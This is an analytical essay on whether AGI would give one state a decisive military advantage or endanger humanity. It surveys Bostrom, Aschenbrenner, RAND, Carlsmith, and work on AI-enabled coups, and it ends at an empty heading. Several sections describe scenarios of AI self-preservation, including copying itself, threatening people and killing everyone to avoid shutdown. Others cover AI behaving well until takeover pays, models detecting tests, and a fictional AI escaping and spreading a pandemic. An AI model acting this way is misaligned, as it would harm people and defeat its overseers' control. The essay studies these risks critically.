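# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Would Be Decisive and Existential for Military and Civilian Affairs

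## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, with some autonomy. Many strategists, AI developers and officials think it would change war, the economy and politics so much that the survival of states, or of humanity, would depend on it. Others expect AGI to be a major technology but think institutions, physical limits and nuclear deterrence would slow its effects.

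The strong version of the claim combines three claims that are usually presented as one. The first is that AGI is different in kind from narrow AI, which developers build or train for one kind of task, such as recognising targets in images or predicting protein shapes. The second is that AGI would be strategically decisive, meaning that the first state to have it could defeat or dominate the rest. The third is that the stakes are existential, meaning that a state, or humanity itself, might not survive. Any of these could be true while the others were false, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

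A state might build an AGI that reliably obeys its operators. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked US senators to imagine a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans, available at the press of a button. If such a workforce could shut down a rival's air defences and command networks within a week, AGI would have decided a war, but humanity would survive under a new balance of power.

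The reverse case, in which everyone suffers and no state gains, is just as easy to construct. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article that Marine Corps University published in February 2026, describes a fictional scenario in which an American AGI takes over US national security systems in May 2030. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AGI concludes that this is a near-certain threat and responds. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, setting humanity back to the seventeenth century, and neither side can tell who won. The scenario is coherent, but it is not evidence of how AGI would behave.

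AGI could also differ fundamentally from narrow AI without being decisive or existential. If several countries built it within months of one another and all kept their nuclear weapons, it might transform office work but leave borders unchanged. AI could also become dangerous before AGI exists. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that could arrive before or after AGI, including an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run a cyber campaign against power grids.

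*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, the political scientist James Fearon accepts some parts of the claim and rejects others. He starts from a RAND list of five problems that AGI might cause: sudden "wonder weapons" that could decide a conflict, a shift in the global balance of power, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI systems that act on their own, and general strategic instability. Fearon thinks wonder weapons and a power shift are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. He thinks the risk of non-experts obtaining weapons of mass destruction deserves more attention, and he offers no considered view on AI that acts on its own.

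### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. He described systems that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

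Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. They placed the systems of September 2023 on a grid of the two ratings.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
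| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (spelling and grammar) | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

Breadth, including the ability to learn new skills, would set AGI apart. Stockfish beats every human at chess, but that brings it no closer to being general. The grid does less to settle the disagreement over what AGI means, though. Most earlier definitions correspond roughly to Competent, while OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional, two levels higher. In 2023, two researchers declared that the language models of the day were already AGI; on this scale, they were describing the lowest level.

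Hendrycks and colleagues instead define AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they measure it by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people. Ten abilities count for 10 percentage points each. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the total is a plain sum, a system could reach 90 percent with no lasting memory, and they warn that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They chose to weight the abilities equally, and different weights would give different scores. The test also leaves out specialised working knowledge by design, so it gives little direct information about what a defence ministry would worry about.

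A related proposal is to stop using the term "AGI" in policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments instead watch for three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They point out that an AI could be a national security concern and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. This seems right as advice on when to raise the alarm. But it doesn't refute the argument that AGI would be decisive, because much of that argument rests on one system having many such abilities together and applying them to problems it wasn't trained on.

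Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition and one sceptical position. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, including the psychological tests and a family that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic family, it could not be settled without evidence of AI replacing labour, and the sceptical position allows no yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally deserves little weight. But it is hard to dispute that these families measure different things and that more capable systems will not by themselves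 bring them into agreement. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered treating AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this test confuses intelligence with commercial value.

Authors disagree even about where narrow AI ends and general AI begins. The Google DeepMind grid classifies ChatGPT as general. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it with Siri and Alexa as narrow, and attributes that view to most experts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching a human cannot be the test of generality. If narrow AI means AI that does one kind of task, a lot of present-day AI is neither narrow nor AGI. For example, a model that writes code, translates and drafts legal letters is not narrow, but it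 may still fall well short of AGI.

Among scholars of war and security, the definitions differ even more, and the differences change the conclusions. Fearon deliberately uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, since people have drawn revolutionary military conclusions from all of it. His scepticism therefore applies to the strongest imaginable system as well as to current ones. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, requires that AGI be capable of improving itself and creating new applications autonomously. Anyone who accepts this definition has already granted part of what is needed for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up. The educated-adult definition doesn't assume this, so anyone using it still has to show that such a system could do AI research unaided.

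Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, defines AGI most strictly, as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. Lindsay puts the chance of such a system appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", partly on the grounds that computers cannot make the moral and institutional commitments that human judgment depends on. But Lindsay also expects AI to beat humans at many specific tasks. Even if Lindsay is right, Mitre's million programmers could still be a concern, because they need only be good at programming.

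Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. On the Google DeepMind grid it is the bottom right-hand corner, some way below the cell where most people would start to speak of AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, however, treats the two terms as synonyms, and by September 2026 President Trump was using "Super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, contrasted his usage with the phrase's original meaning. Officials who promise or fear superintelligence may therefore mean any of these, so their meaning is worth checking.

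### What "decisive" means

The most demanding meaning of "decisive" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page adds that the lead required depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant power might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. For example, the United States and Russia can each destroy the other, but neither dominates the world.

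Writers on defence often mean something more modest. A contributor to Small Wars Journal predicted in August 2026 that AI will entirely control at least the crucial early engagements of a war, and that any military that keeps humans in the loop will lose. That claim is about winning battles, whereas RAND's wonder weapon could decide a whole conflict. A first-mover advantage is weaker than either, because it can be any benefit, however small or brief, from getting a technology before rivals do. For example, a country that gets AGI six months early and sells better software as a result has a first-mover advantage, but that alone would not let it rule the world.

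Between great powers, the obstacle to anything stronger is the secure second strike. This is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any first attack, for instance by launching them from submarines that the attacker cannot find. While a state keeps that ability, even a rival with far better technology cannot invade it or destroy its government without risking the loss of its own cities.

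The main alternative to the view that AGI would be decisive is to treat it as a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, improves over time and spreads into most of the economy. Such a technology can shift world power over decades without any country ever being able to dictate terms. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape, much as earlier innovations that do not work by physical force have done. The two views can overlap, since a country that absorbed a general-purpose technology much faster than its rivals might gain a very large lead, but they lead to different expectations about speed.

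### Two meanings of "existential"

In writing on international security, "existential" usually refers to threats to the state. Henry Kissinger and three co-authors, whom Lindsay quotes, foresee "a security dilemma of existential nature" as countries rush to be first with AGI. (In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe.) Mueller describes leaders who expect that falling too far behind in AI could threaten their state's survival or its position as a leading power. These are different fears, and the second is hardly existential. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, draws on a body of political theory which holds that leaders who call something an existential threat are, by doing so, asking for emergency measures outside the normal rules.

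In writing on AI safety, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thinks that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

A state can end while its people live on, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, so a threat to a state's existence is not always a threat to humanity's. The difference matters for policy because a government afraid for its own survival has a reason to build AGI faster than its rivals, while one afraid for humanity has a reason to stop the work everywhere, including at home. The two threats overlap if a state uses AGI to impose a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe for humanity even if it killed nobody. An AGI that obeys its owner is therefore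 safe for humanity only if the owner is tolerable or can one day lose power.

### Where AI stands, and the three positions

By December 2026 these are practical questions. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027, with AI speeding up research in what could become a runaway loop. Militaries use AI too. The contributor to Small Wars Journal credits Smart Maven, a US military system that combines hundreds of data sources, with making targeting five times faster, but still classes today's AI as narrow. Forecasts differ widely. In September 2025 Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply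 than people, while Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Events of the past year fit Brundage's forecast better, though the two were not predicting quite the same thing. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, suspect that the threshold for AGI may be unknowable even when a company crosses it.

There are three main positions in the debate. The decisive-advantage position holds that the first state with AGI, or with the superintelligence that follows, could overpower all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is a popular statement of this position and predicts that the winner would have "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". The shared-danger position, held by Yudkowsky among others, is that AGI or its successors would endanger everyone, including the people who built it, so there may be no winner. The major-but-not-decisive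 position holds that AGI would matter a great deal but would not let one state dominate. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues for this position from the history of war, in which opponents adapt and nuclear weapons protect core interests. Weisiger expects military AI to destabilise politics only if leaders come to believe that its effects will be more immediate than they are.

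## The case that the first state with AGI gains a decisive advantage

The argument for a decisive advantage is a chain of five premises. Few authors state all five, and different people defend different parts of the argument.

1. AGI can do the work of AI researchers, so whoever has it can automate AI research.
2. Automated research soon produces superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence compresses decades of military and industrial progress into a few years.
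4. A rival that is even slightly behind cannot catch up or defend itself in time.
5. The leader can use its advantage to secure its position for good.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and collects statements from its proponents. For the first two premises, it cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who describe an "intelligence recursion" in which AI improves AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends all five premises and is the main defender of the third. For the fourth, the paper quotes a fundraising pitch in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That prediction was about business rivals, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also applied the idea to states, and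 hopes that democracies can turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable one.

In this argument, AGI matters mostly because it would build superintelligence, which would provide the decisive advantage. The argument also assumes that developers can control these systems. Amadori and colleagues point out that anyone who rejects this assumption but accepts the rest of the argument would expect humanity to lose control.

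### Bostrom's argument about timing

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale traces the idea to before Bostrom's book. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted that self-improving machines would overturn everything we know. Yudkowsky, whom Vinge influenced, thought the process might take only days or hours. In 2005 Bostrom discussed a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and asked whether AI could make one permanent.

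Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that whether one project gains an overwhelming lead depends on how long AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it. If this "takeoff" lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together and none will have an overwhelming lead. For anything in between, he thought either outcome was possible.

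To estimate how far apart rivals might be, he looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country trailed the first by roughly 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for a satellite launch, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

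His worked example shows how a modest lead could be enough. Suppose an AI takes twelve months to go from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches a "crossover point", where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. If the leader starts six months ahead, it finishes when its rival is only at month six, three months short of the crossover. If the lead were only two months, the rival would already be past the crossover by then, and the contest would be much closer.

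If the leader is six months ahead, its rival will also have a superintelligence by the end of that time unless somebody stops it. The leader will have advanced further by then, but a rival with its own superintelligence will be much harder to stop. The leader therefore has about six months to act, and Bostrom says it could use that time to disable the competing projects.

He also considered imitation. A follower can usually catch up more easily by copying the leader's ideas, but one that has fallen too far behind may be unable to use what it copies. An AI system might also keep secrets better than a human organisation, since it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

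Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that new technologies usually spread. Inventors tend to sell or lease them, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This is a good objection to the idea that a small team could take over, but it is weaker when the leader is a large state. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its productivity to match all the others combined.

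Bostrom thought governments that saw superintelligence coming would probably nationalise promising projects at home and might steal or destroy those abroad.

Bostrom treated the fifth premise more carefully than many later writers. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and he thinks it may have been able to gain a decisive military advantage. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike. Instead, in 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb three years later.

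Bostrom lists several reasons why people might not use such an advantage. States rarely risk everything for a chance of much more, and they cannot be sure how an unprecedented act will turn out. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of those sixty can then turn on the other twenty-five. And conquest by nuclear war would have done appalling harm. Bostrom thought these concerns would restrain an AI system less than a human government. They would also weaken if a leader could disarm everyone else by pressing a button, without hurting anybody. For a state run by people, the fifth premise therefore depends on how easily the state could win and how much harm winning would do.

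### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner applied this argument to countries. His *Situational Awareness* describes a race between an American-led alliance of democracies and China, with the survival of the free world at stake. Ben Zweibelson, the military theorist who wrote *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the essay draws heavily on Bostrom without citing him. Bostrom had left open who would win and whether anyone would, but Aschenbrenner was much more confident that being first would be decisive.

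Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the military value of a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers to defeat an entrenched force. Yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Aschenbrenner gives the coalition's losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights.

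He then supposes that superintelligence would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of progress, the same gap as in the Gulf War, and could decide a war.

By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead amounts to only a five-year gap in equipment, which rarely settles a war. Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but this claim depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might then be decisive by themselves, for instance by shutting down a rival's forces through hacking.

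The Gulf War is good evidence that a state with better technology can win a war quickly and with few losses, but weaker evidence that it can dominate other states. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent decades building its equipment and training with it. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for twelve years after the defeat.

Aschenbrenner does address nuclear weapons, and this is his boldest claim. He thinks it likely that superintelligence would let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, which would be a disarming first strike. He describes three ways of doing it:

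- Better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines, as well as mobile missile launchers.
- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them.
- Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

On missile defence, he points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same rate would let three through, so his case depends on the robot factories. He also mentions remotely deactivating all nuclear weapons but doesn't say how. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contributors disagree on whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance.

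In support of the third premise, he adds that automated labour could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, so that the leader would outproduce its rivals as well as out-invent them. He admits that unknown limits and frictions could slow this down, but argues that a decisive military advantage wouldn't require anything godlike.

In his version of the fifth premise, the United States offers China and others a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. They get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, and in return they accept limits on superintelligence. He thinks they would agree because they would know they had lost. He also wants the offer to prevent a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western effort. But if a rival can still do serious damage at that point, the leader's advantage is not yet decisive.

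Aschenbrenner thought the United States would have to work to keep its lead. He thought China could make good enough chips, and noted that it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. His main concern was that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even a finished AGI. A stolen copy would wipe out most of the lead overnight. He therefore wanted the United States to make the fourth premise true by locking down its laboratories.

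### RAND's two problems of power

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a more guarded account in February 2025. Mitre (2025) presented it to a Senate subcommittee the next month in testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Two of the five problems concern power between states.

The first is the wonder weapon. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to retaliate by cyberattack. This is much narrower than Aschenbrenner's claim, since the victim could still have missile submarines at sea. Mitre said only that his million programmers could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, and he asked what the government would do if a company announced such a model within the next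 few years.

The second problem is a systemic shift in power, which would come from armed forces adopting AGI on a large scale. Adoption on that scale could change whether it is easier to hide forces or find them, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise decisions or delegate them. Mitre relies on the history of military innovation, which suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than being the first to invent it. If so, a country could be second to develop AGI and still gain the most from it, which contradicts the fourth premise.

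On instability, another of the five problems, Mitre warned that what states believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do.

RAND presents all five as possibilities to plan for, and Mitre often uses "might" and "could" in his testimony. He called the emergence of AGI "plausible" and its timing uncertain. Mitre and Predd have since said they accept AGI as a technically credible possibility because assuming otherwise could leave the United States with no ideas when it arrives. In a video that accompanies the testimony, Mitre advised the government to let its staff experiment with AI, look for possible routes to a wonder weapon, and prepare for surprises such as China getting ahead. One can accept all of this without believing that the first state with AGI would dominate the rest.

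Other RAND researchers have moved further from the idea of winning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keeping its options open, whatever course the technology takes.

### Weaker and stronger versions

In *Genesis*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) foresee a security dilemma. Their prediction concerns what countries will fear before any of them has a decisive advantage, and it could come true even if none ever gains one. In a companion essay, which Vandenbroeck reposted as *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the three predict that AI will become "a key determinant of order in the world", which falls well short of saying that one country would control that order. A reviewer for American Diplomacy (2025) read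 the book as a warning about power concentrating in corporations or autocracies, and as a call for new alliances to set global standards for AI.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, is more openly concerned with winning. Its January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, recommends several "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, including a large AGI computing cluster on a military base, under a general. The memo also calls for options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that a rival turns against the United States. A US congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI two months earlier.

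The memo ends with the promise that America can "secure dominance for the next century". Its argument is that AGI is the next general-purpose technology, after machines, electricity and digital computing, and that America could lose leadership to China "over time". This supports investing heavily, but it gives no reason why rivals would become unable to respond, so it doesn't justify the promise of a century of dominance.

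Zweibelson makes the strongest claim, writing in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that once a rival wins the race to AGI, there is no other way to regain military parity. He thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence might take less than a year. If the United States got there in early 2028 with China three to six months behind, he doubts that the lead would be decisive, but he thinks a lead of one or two years might be.

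He also argues, as the others mostly do not, that if losing the race is final, a country about to lose has a reason to strike first, with nuclear weapons if necessary, while the leader is still vulnerable. And he doubts the winner would be safe, because AGI could turn on the people who built it. So he is surest of all about the fourth premise, but doesn't think humans can rely on the fifth.

These statements are less independent than they look. Schmidt co-wrote both *Genesis* and *Superintelligence Strategy* and founded the think tank behind the memo. Zweibelson relies heavily on Bostrom and Aschenbrenner. Their agreement is evidence that the idea has spread among influential people, but only weak evidence that it is true.

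### The premise that carries most weight

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, that a rival slightly behind cannot respond in time. The first three could be true of several countries at once. If the United States and China both automated AI research and reached superintelligence within weeks of each other, both might gain decades of military progress, but neither could dictate to the other. Accepting the fourth premise makes the fifth much easier to accept, since a leader whose rivals cannot respond can take its time.

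The fourth premise claims that a lead in AI grows, or at least lasts, and that the leader can turn it into power over a nuclear-armed rival before that rival catches up or attacks. The second claim depends partly on how long weapons take to build. Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors would be needed in enormous numbers, and even automated factories would take time to make them. If that takes two years, a six-month lead is too short, however intelligent the system. A leader with only six months would need something that works almost entirely through software, such as a cyberattack that disables the rival's AI programme or its forces.

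Much of the argument holds even if this premise is only partly true. If the lead grows but nuclear retaliation remains possible, the leader could defeat countries without nuclear weapons, much as the coalition defeated Iraq, and might win limited wars near a nuclear-armed rival's borders, but it could not safely threaten that rival's survival. If the lead is large but brief, the leader would have unusual bargaining power for a time, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, which ended without a settlement. If leads close quickly, only RAND's systemic shift remains, in which the gains go to whoever adopts AGI best.

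If governments believe the premise, it affects their behaviour even if it is false. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, attributed the new AGI race to the concern that whoever gets there first could gain a permanent advantage. A government that believes this and is losing the race has a reason to sabotage the leader, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their proposals around that reaction.

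## The case that AGI endangers everyone, including its builders

People who think AGI endangers everyone doubt that whoever builds it will control it and that the winner will then be safe, both of which the case for a decisive advantage assumes. They give three separate arguments that AGI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Developers might lose control of AI systems with aims nobody intended. A few people might use obedient AI to seize power permanently. Or people in general might gradually lose their influence as firms and governments stop needing them. The last two arguments mostly concern civilian life, and neither requires AI to disobey anyone.

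### Losing control of AI systems

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AGI endangers everyone, including its builders. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) retraces their reasoning. Engineers set up billions of numbers, and a training process adjusts them over several months until the AI model performs well. The model's behaviour comes from this process rather than from code written line by line, and nobody can work out from the numbers what the model will do in a new situation.

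Training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. But its goals may not be the ones its trainers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, yet humans ended up craving ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way, producing systems with strange goals that show only once the systems have new options.

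An AI with strange goals could be dangerous without hating anyone, because staying switched on and gaining money, computers and influence would help it achieve almost any goal. In the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio describes what a superintelligence might do to preserve itself. It could copy itself across the internet and sway people through persuasion or threats. Once it had robots and no longer needed humans, it could kill everyone so that nobody could turn it off.

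Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about how this would end but don't claim to know when. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, compares their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said when the first bomb would be ready.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a more cautious version of the argument. Carlsmith split it into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

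| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
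| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and a year later he had raised it to more than 10 percent. As of December 2026, the first two premises look close to settled, since AI systems solve research problems that had defeated the best mathematicians and companies compete to sell AI that acts on its own. Setting both premises to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives an estimate of about 10 percent.

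### Why the product can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here only because each is conditional on the premises before it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the premises as unconditional claims. Multiplying the probabilities of those claims would be valid only if the claims were independent, which they clearly aren't.

Even when estimating conditional probabilities, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would be strong evidence that the problem is hard and that institutions are coping badly, so the chance of something worse should go up a lot. Someone who pictures today's world while judging the fifth premise will underestimate its probability.

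The number of premises also affects the result. Someone who gives no premise more than 90 percent can reach at most 53 percent with six premises, but 73 percent with three. Carlsmith tested this by rewriting his argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking with six. Raising each of his first five probabilities by ten points more than doubles the result, from 5 to 12 percent, and his own low and high guesses gave results from about 1 to 40 percent.

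The product also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, for instance if people built such systems out of curiosity rather than because of a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats it as a lower bound. In an EA Forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a critic objected that 5 percent implies 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the critic considered far too confident. But Carlsmith points out that judging the conclusion all at once can hide how many things have to go wrong.

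The breakdown is more useful for showing where people disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider the last four premises nearly certain, at least for superintelligence. Of those four, Carlsmith gave only 40 percent each to the premises that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and that the damage grows until humanity has lost power.

The second of these looks like the weakest step. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the defeat of everyone on Earth, and people would respond. Kraus suggests that developers could use cheap AI models to watch the more capable ones, and that laboratories could make their systems and their stocks of germs harder to steal. An AI trying to take over might also face billions of other capable AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to steer those AIs either, so the AIs might work together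 and leave people out. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term goals has reason to behave well until seizing power is worth the risk, so the early damage that would alert people might never come.

Much of this argument depends on whether there is a sharp break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. If there is, methods that worked before the break may fail after it, just as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. If abilities grow more smoothly, each generation of AI can help check the next. Kraus finds that the book doesn't clearly explain why the break should be so sharp. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own work critics say will destroy the world, also question the book's evidence.

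The book illustrates its argument with a story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training. Sable escapes and starts a pandemic, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus thought it implausible that a company would do no real safety testing on such a system. By 2026, developers and outside evaluators were testing leading models and investigating incidents, as he would have expected. The tests are far from conclusive, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that leading models can often tell when they are being tested.

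### A coup that needs few people

A coup normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to control the streets and officials to keep the country running. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this safeguard by replacing them.

For this to work, AI has to do those people's jobs and obey the plotters rather than the law, and the plotters need better AI than whoever resists them. Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could commission military AI that is loyal to the leader personally. Insiders at an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that the government later installs. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the takeover. Bostrom thought that fear of one another would partly restrain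 conspirators, but a workforce of reliably obedient AIs would not form factions against them.

Bengio raises a similar worry in a paper published by the Aspen Strategy Group. He thinks modern democracy grew out of a world where no single person could easily defeat a majority that could communicate and organise. The first superintelligence could end that balance, and people might justify using it by saying their opponents would otherwise do so first.

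Solving the problem of controlling AI would make a coup easier, because plotters need AI that obeys them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that reducing the risk of losing control may increase the risk of a coup in this way. But a failed coup could also lead to a loss of control. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one contributor argued that plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use humans to keep it in check, so an AI with its own aims could take power for itself.

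The weakest step in the argument is from a coup to an existential catastrophe. Seizing one country would be terrible for its people, but other countries would remain, some of them with nuclear weapons. For humanity to lose its future, the new regime would have to dominate the world and stay in power. That requires a decisive strategic advantage, so the doubts about whether a lead in AI can produce one apply here too. A coup in a single country requires much less, but it would still need human soldiers until machines could do their work. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers' ability to refuse provides.

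### Losing influence gradually

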